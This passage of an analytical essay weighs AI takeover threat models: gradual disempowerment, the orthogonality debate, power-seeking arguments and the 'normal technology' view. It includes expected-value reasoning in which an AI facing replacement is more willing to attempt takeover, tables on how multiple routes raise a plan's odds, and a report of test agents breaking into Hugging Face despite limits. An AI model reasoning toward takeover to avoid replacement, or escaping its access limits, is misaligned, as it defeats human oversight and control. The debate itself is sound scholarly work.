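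This scenario explains better than most where the materials come from, since people supply them out of fear of a rival. It depends heavily on how much AI can speed up AI research, and on leaders trusting a system whose aims they can't check. Kokotajlo and his coauthors have since changed their dates more than once. In November 2025, he gave his estimate as around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. A delay leaves the steps unchanged but gives people longer to prevent them.

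### Power that people hand over

People could also lose control without any AI planning to take it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen gradually as companies and governments replace workers, advisers and officials with AI that does the job better or more cheaply. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need their taxes, labour and cooperation. If AI supplied most of what a government needs, its leaders would have less reason to care what citizens want.

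This threat model requires hardly any reasoning beyond the human level, because the people who deploy the AI give it the power to act. A bank might let it approve loans, or an army might let it fly drones. It is harder to show that people couldn't take that power back. One company can't easily stop using AI while its competitors continue. A government could change the rules for all of them, but only if it noticed the problem in time and enough people still knew how to do the work.

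The power an AI would need also depends on the outcome. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes between AI controlling people illegitimately, people losing the ability to build good lives, and humanity losing its influence over the future of civilisation. He concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI to gain extreme power, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. For example, an AI that could switch off a country's electricity might be able to blackmail its government, but other countries would still make their own decisions.

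The table lists what each threat model requires besides good reasoning.

| Threat model | Information | Available actions | Materials | Time | Human consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's superpowers | How new technology will behave, from few experiments | Internet access and hired help | Other people's laboratories, then its own factories | Enough to prepare in secret | Helpers who don't know the plan |
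| Yudkowsky and Soares's story | How a new virus will affect people | Copies on outside computers, money, helpers | Chips, a laboratory, later robots | Enough to prepare in secret | Helpers at first, then desperate survivors |
| Carlsmith's argument | How power works in the real world | Whatever its users allow or it can seize | Depends on the route | Before 2070 | A decision to deploy it |
| Karnofsky's copies | What skilled people know | Millions of copies working together | Chips and a safe place to run them | Enough to secure that place | Some human allies |
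| *AI 2027* | Results of AI experiments | Government and military roles | Robot factories | A few years | Trust from political leaders |
| Gradual loss of control | What the replaced workers knew | Jobs and decisions that people hand over | Whatever people build for it | Probably years or decades | Consent at nearly every step |

### A charge of equivocation

To equivocate is to use a word in two senses as if it had only one. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for AI risk does this with "intelligence". They reduce the case to two premises:

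- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Philosophers call this the orthogonality thesis.

Together these seem to imply that a superintelligent AI could have a goal that leads to human extinction, and that nobody could stop it.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The claim about control is about *general intelligence*, the kind people have, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental intelligence*, skill at finding the means to a given goal.

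Neither general nor instrumental intelligence seems to work for both premises. An AI with general intelligence might decide that its goal was a bad one and change it, so we can't assume that it could have any goal. An AI with only instrumental intelligence might be no more dangerous than a Go program, which plays superbly but considers nothing outside the board. To become dangerous, the program would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI that can realise this couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

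Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the AI could consider this idea and reject it. Intelligence helps an agent avoid false beliefs as well as find true ones, so a more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the Moon is made of green cheese. If an AI judges everything by how many games of Go it wins, nothing matters more by its own standard than winning at Go.

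Similarly, an AI that wants to make paperclips might ask whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It would judge the change by how many paperclips would result, and would usually keep its goal. Häggström allows exceptions. If a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip maker changed its goal, and promised to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did, the paperclip maker would agree. Häggström also leaves open how far his reply holds if there are objective moral truths.

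His reply seems to adequately answer this charge. People can fully understand an ethical argument and still not act on it. Bales and colleagues add that some people in history threatened large parts of humanity without reconsidering their goals in the way Müller and Cannon describe. There is a risk if even some superintelligent systems would keep a dangerous goal.

However, showing that an AI could have a dangerous goal doesn't show that it probably would. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses writers on AI risk of defending only the possibility and then arguing as if they had shown it was likely.

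Häggström says that a sufficiently high level of instrumental intelligence is just what an AI needs to fill the world with paperclips, because "achieving goals is exactly what instrumental intelligence is defined to be good at". This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which includes success. If we use that definition throughout, we can't call an AI superintelligent until we have reason to think it would succeed in situations like ours, and high scores in mathematics or programming aren't enough to show that.

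If "intelligence" means reasoning ability throughout the argument, it is easier to show that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect. The argument can still work, but loss of control doesn't follow from this definition. It also needs the premise that such an AI would have or could get enough information and available actions to escape control. Threat models are attempts to show that this premise is true.

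### Whether an AI would try

*Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) makes the step from intelligence to effectiveness explicit. One premise is that people can build AI systems that are smarter than humans and have goals. A separate premise is that these systems would be extremely effective at pursuing their goals. Most of the paper is about whether the systems would seek power at people's expense, but it also explains why the answer depends on what they can do.

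"Power" can mean control over resources that matter to humanity, such as money, iron or other people's work. It can also mean being able to reach a goal even if something goes wrong. A traveller with taxi money has more of this second kind of power than one without, because she can still get to the airport if the bus breaks down. Nearly any agent with a distant goal has reason to want plans that still work when something unexpected happens, but such plans needn't involve controlling many resources. Levinstein and Rushing point out that most people would accept an easy $10 million, while many would avoid becoming president of the United States. An AI that wanted to calculate digits of π might likewise prefer to have a healthy economy make its chips than to seize the chip factories.

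An AI's best plan also depends on what it starts with besides intelligence, such as internet access, money or a body. An AI without a body might want people around to trade with. The limits on what it can do therefore affect both whether it attempts a takeover and whether it succeeds.

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to an AI, a failed one is worth 0, and cooperating with people is worth 60. If the AI maximises expected value, it will attempt a takeover only if the chance of success is above 60%. But if it expects people to replace it soon, cooperating might be worth only 5, and it would then attempt a takeover at any chance above 5%. An AI that is unlikely to succeed could therefore still be dangerous if it expects to gain little from cooperating.

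Levinstein and Rushing estimate a 25% chance that an advanced AI would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence. They think an extremely high or low estimate would be unreasonable unless we know the AI's goals and starting position.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading arguments don't show that AI would seek power to the point of disempowering humanity. He notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an AI could find power useful but be unwilling to disempower humanity to get it.

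Thorstad also asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it said no and gave moral reasons. That is some evidence that models understand what people want, but weak evidence of how they would act, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face could presumably have explained why doing so was wrong.

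Grace objects that the usual argument for AI catastrophe would apply to companies too. They have goals, can do things no individual can, and often seek power, yet people don't generally expect them to destroy humanity. A defender can answer that companies consist of people, who can restrain them. Grace says the argument then has to mention this difference. The difference is important, though it may shrink as companies replace their staff with AI.

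### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus on power in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They expect AI to change the economy about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit much from electricity because their owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs around it.

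Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to be slow to let AI take actions with serious consequences, often for good reason. One tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer.

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment, and think it matters more than intelligence. They accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, but argue that this leads to a loss of control only if AI also gains power. They would limit that power by giving each system only the access its task requires, monitoring it, making its actions reversible and having it stop automatically when it crosses a limit. These measures limit what an AI can do without making it reason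 less well.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will be much more capable than people who use AI. Grace similarly argues that an AI that makes art may be far faster than an artist of 2015, but hardly faster than an artist of 2022 who has AI tools. The comparison is fair as long as people can trust their tools and have time to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that in chess, a person working with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. They think few real tasks are like this, because speed seldom matters so much.

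The persuasion experiments suggest that speed matters more often than that, since AI beat coached debaters largely by writing more in the same time. But Narayanan and Kapoor predict only that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. They point out that people often give to charity willingly, so the money AI raised for Save the Children doesn't refute the prediction. The amount raised does make their view that human persuaders are already near the limit less plausible.

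The break-ins of 2026 are a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They think the risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. OpenAI had also meant to keep those agents off the internet, which shows that a company can decide to limit what an AI can do and still fail to do it.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, whereas *AI 2027* relies on governments giving AI military power. In November 2025, they and several *AI 2027* authors published a joint statement in Asterisk magazine. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much more general systems existed, and that such systems would not be normal if they arrived soon. They also agreed that AI shouldn't control critical systems. Much of their remaining disagreement is about how soon the more general systems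 could arrive and how quickly people would adopt them.

### One route is enough

Defenders of these threat models can reply that a takeover needs only one route that works, so showing that intelligence helps only up to a point in some projects doesn't show that the same limit applies to a takeover. An AI that can't predict the weather or turn the Moon into computers can choose a plan that requires neither. A good planner would look for steps that take little effort to try, produce results quickly and need few people to agree, as in attacks on computer networks.

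Having several ways to carry out each step can make a plan much more likely to succeed. Suppose a plan has five steps, each method for a step has an independent 50% chance of working, and the AI can try every method without anyone stopping it. The last column shows what happens if one of the five steps has only one method, with a 10% chance of working.

| Methods for each ordinary step | Chance of success if all five steps are ordinary | Chance if one step has a single 10% method |
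|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 51% | 6% |
| 10 | over 99% | 10% |

If all the steps are ordinary, having more ways to do each one turns an unlikely plan into a nearly certain one. But if one step is a bottleneck with a 10% chance of success, the plan can't have more than a 10% chance, however many ways the AI has of doing everything else. A sceptic should therefore look for a difficult step that every plan has to include.

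An AI that killed everyone before it had robots to run power stations and chip factories would soon lose its electricity. In both *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's story, people help to provide the robots, which makes replacing human workers easier but means the AI needs people's cooperation for years. A threat model that ends with AI in control of living people could avoid this step, because people would still do the work.

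The AI also has to recognise which plan will work. Suppose it has ten plans that look equally good, only one of them would work, and each failure gives people a 50% chance of stopping it permanently. If it tries the plans in random order, it succeeds about 20% of the time. A better reasoner might rule out some of the bad plans in advance, but only if it has information that distinguishes them from the one that works.

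People sometimes fill gaps in a threat model by saying that a superintelligence would find a way. That is reasonable if we have grounds to think a way exists, as we do for breaking into old software. But no superintelligence could build a perpetual motion machine, because physics rules it out. A threat model therefore needs evidence, for each stage of a takeover, that an agent with the resources available at that stage could carry it out.

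Yudkowsky and Soares's chess comparison doesn't supply that evidence. Spectators expect the program to win because it has beaten strong players many times, in games where both sides start with the same pieces. No AI has taken over a society, and one that tried would start without most of the resources its opponents have.

A defender can fairly answer that our failure to think of a route is weak evidence that none exists, since a better reasoner might think of one. That is a good reason to stay uncertain, but it doesn't make any particular route likely. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone would die, so they have to show that at least one route would very probably work even if people resisted. Carlsmith needs to show much less, because a 5% or 10% chance of permanent disempowerment is already a serious risk. Someone who thinks a takeover is impossible has to rule out every route, including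 those in which people hand the AI most of its power. Doubts about raw intelligence do little to rule out routes of that kind.
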